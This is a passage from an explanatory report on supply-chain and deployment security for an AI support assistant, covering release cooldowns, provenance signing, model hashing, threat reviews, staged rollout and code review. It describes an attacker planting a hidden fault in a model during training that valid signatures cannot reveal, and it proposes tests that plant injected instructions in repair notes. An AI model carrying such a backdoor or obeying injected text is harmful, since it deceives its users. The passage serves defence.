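The main Python installers now support waiting periods for new releases, and Dependabot waits three days by default, except for security fixes. Before that default, most projects that adopted waiting periods for a reason Tanaka and colleagues could identify did so for security. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from a program that checks settings. One other project misspelt the setting, so its updates weren't delayed. A default protects teams that would make this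 mistake or never look for the option.

How well a waiting period protects a team also depends on which date the tool counts from. For add-ons to GitHub's build service, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Because build add-ons often have access to credentials, teams should also pin them to exact contents.

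insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting is effective, and Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that it relies on other people to install the release first. PyPI did receive 13 reports from users about the March releases, and fewer early users would mean fewer reports.

Paterson proposes that the registry hold new releases in a queue, so that everyone gets the same delay. Linux distributions already do something similar. Nesbitt notes that a package in Debian, a widely used distribution, first enters an unstable version and moves to a testing version after 2 to 10 days. A registry would need a fast route for urgent fixes, and attackers would try to use it.

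### Signed builds and models

Pinning ensures that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been malicious from the start. A provenance attestation lets a user check how someone built it. Two open standards do most of this work:

- **in-toto** describes the whole route from source code to release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the files that went in and came out. A program then checks that the right party signed each record and that every step started from the previous step's output.
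- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge a build's record. At level 1 a record exists. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the steps that developers control.

These records can expose a file that someone swapped after the build or that came from the wrong source, as with the October LiteLLM image, but only if a program on the user's side checks them.

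A developer can sign a model in the same way, by hashing every file in the model's folder and signing the list of hashes. Before the support assistant loads new weights, its serving program would recalculate the hashes and stop if any differed from the signed list. This check takes a few minutes per update and keeps the program from loading weights that an intruder has replaced on disk or in transit.

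### Why a signature can't prove how a model was trained

For ordinary software, an independent team can go further than checking a signature by rebuilding the same source code and comparing the hashes of the two builds. If the build is repeatable, every bit should match, and a difference is a sign of tampering.

This comparison doesn't work for training. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors divide the work into parallel parts whose order varies between runs. The differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs on the same data and machines produce different weights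 even if nobody tampers with either one.

A mismatch between two sets of weights is therefore not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a training cluster and produces a model with a hidden fault. The cluster signs the model as usual, and the model's SLSA and in-toto records are valid. Users can't check the claim, so they have to trust whoever signed the model.

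Cesarano and Monperrus discuss three partial remedies. They think the most practical is to split the work into repeatable and unrepeatable parts. Outsiders can rerun the data cleaning, file conversion and weight compression, then compare hashes of the results. Only the training step still depends on trust. For the support assistant, this would catch an intruder who altered the repair manuals during cleaning, but not one who changed the training program as it ran.

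A team could also train several times to learn how much untampered runs vary, and investigate a model that falls outside the normal range. But retraining a large model even once may cost too much, and a model with a hidden fault that affects only a rare phrase might still fall within the range. The remaining option is special hardware that signs a record of the program it runs. The signature makes the record harder to forge but doesn't show that the training data were clean. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

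### Checking changes before release

A team can verify every part of a system and still connect the parts dangerously, so it should hold a short threat review whenever someone adds a data source, a tool or a permission. A program can monitor the files that list these and block the release until a reviewer has determined who can write to the new source, what the new tool can change, which existing sources can influence the tool, and whose permissions it uses.

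This keeps the work small because connecting the contractor's agent raises the number of routes in the support assistant from 12 to 20, which leaves the reviewer eight new ones to examine, including one from the repair notes to a booking. The review won't start if a supplier changes an outside tool, as happened with many tools in Kraishan's data. To detect this, the team can store a hash of each tool's description and disconnect the tool if the hash changes.

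Automated tests should cover the path an attacker would use. The company can put 100 repair notes with harmless injected instructions into a test copy and check whether the model follows any of them. If it follows none, its true failure rate on notes of that kind could still be about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. Attackers will also try wording that the tests don't include. The tests are therefore better for detecting that an update has weakened a defence than for proving that the defence is sound.

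In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of customers. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, the team has a 39% chance of seeing it in 500 conversations and a 95% chance in 3,000. Security flaws often produce no symptoms until someone attacks, so the company has to run a test attack itself. It could plant an invented order with an invented address, have a test account ask for the address, and stop the release if the filter lets it through. Staged releases also delay urgent fixes for most customers, unless the team can skip the stages.

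Rolling an AI system back to its previous version may mean restoring several parts together. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for the whole assembly that would record the model, adapter, prompt, search index and filters, and which versions work together. Even then, rollback restores any flaw that the new version had fixed. It also does not undo what the model wrote to its memory, so the team needs dated copies of the memory too. A company that rents its model may be unable to roll back unless its contract requires the provider to keep the old version.

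### Whether reviewers can keep pace

People can't read all the code that machines now write, as the company with the "2x mandate" found. A team can still require a person to read every change to sign-in code, permissions, tools, filters and the build pipeline.

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 changes a week, and coding agents have raised the total to 200, of which 20 touch sensitive code. The reviewers can read all 20 and 80 of the others. If output doubles every year and the sensitive share stays the same, sensitive changes alone will exceed 100 a week after about 2.3 years. Reviewing sensitive changes first therefore delays the point at which reviewers can't keep up with them. It also misses changes whose danger isn't obvious from where they are in the code, such as removing the length limit on repair notes.

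AI reviewers can do some of the code review. If the model that wrote the code and the model that reviews it each miss half of all flaws independently, a quarter get through. That rises to half if both miss the same flaws, because the review then catches nothing the first model missed. A team can measure this by planting known flaws in test changes and counting how many each reviewer finds.

Reducing how much depends on review is more sustainable. A database that enforces each customer's permissions will block a stranger's request even if nobody noticed a mistake in the order tool, and a memory-safe language prevents many mistakes before code reaches a reviewer. Where neither is possible, the team can limit how many sensitive changes it accepts each week. The drawback is that agents will then produce code faster than the team can use it, though the team can see this happening.

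### The support assistant's controls in order

The appliance maker has a small team, so it should start with controls that are cheap, that work without constant attention and that protect against the worst losses. RAND's list of common failures includes overly broad permissions, shared credentials and programs that trust a model's output, which supports starting with access. A reasonable order is:

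1. Make the database enforce each customer's access to orders, and cap what the contractor's agent can spend.
2. Switch off image and video input, and remove the long-term memory if few customers use it. Without the memory, the routes fall from 20 to 12.
3. Install packages from a lock file with hashes, wait three days for ordinary releases, and take confirmed security fixes at once.
4. Separate the publishing step from the rest of the build pipeline and replace its stored token with a short-lived one.
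5. Generate an inventory at every build, and record which model, prompt, index and filter ran together so that the team can restore them.
6. Require a threat review for new connections and a human reviewer for sensitive code.
7. Check the hashes of the weights before loading them. If the company adapted a public model, a thief would gain only the adaptation, so strict limits on outgoing data can wait.

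A developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would move the weights, and the staff access controls that protect them, to the top of the order.

The list leaves out a vulnerability scanner, which the team should add only when it has time to read the warnings. A scanner is another dependency with its own updates and supplier, as are mirrors, inventory generators and AI reviewers. When the company adds a scanner, it should pin the scanner to exact contents, download the latest list of known flaws separately, and then run the scanner on a machine with no credentials or internet access.
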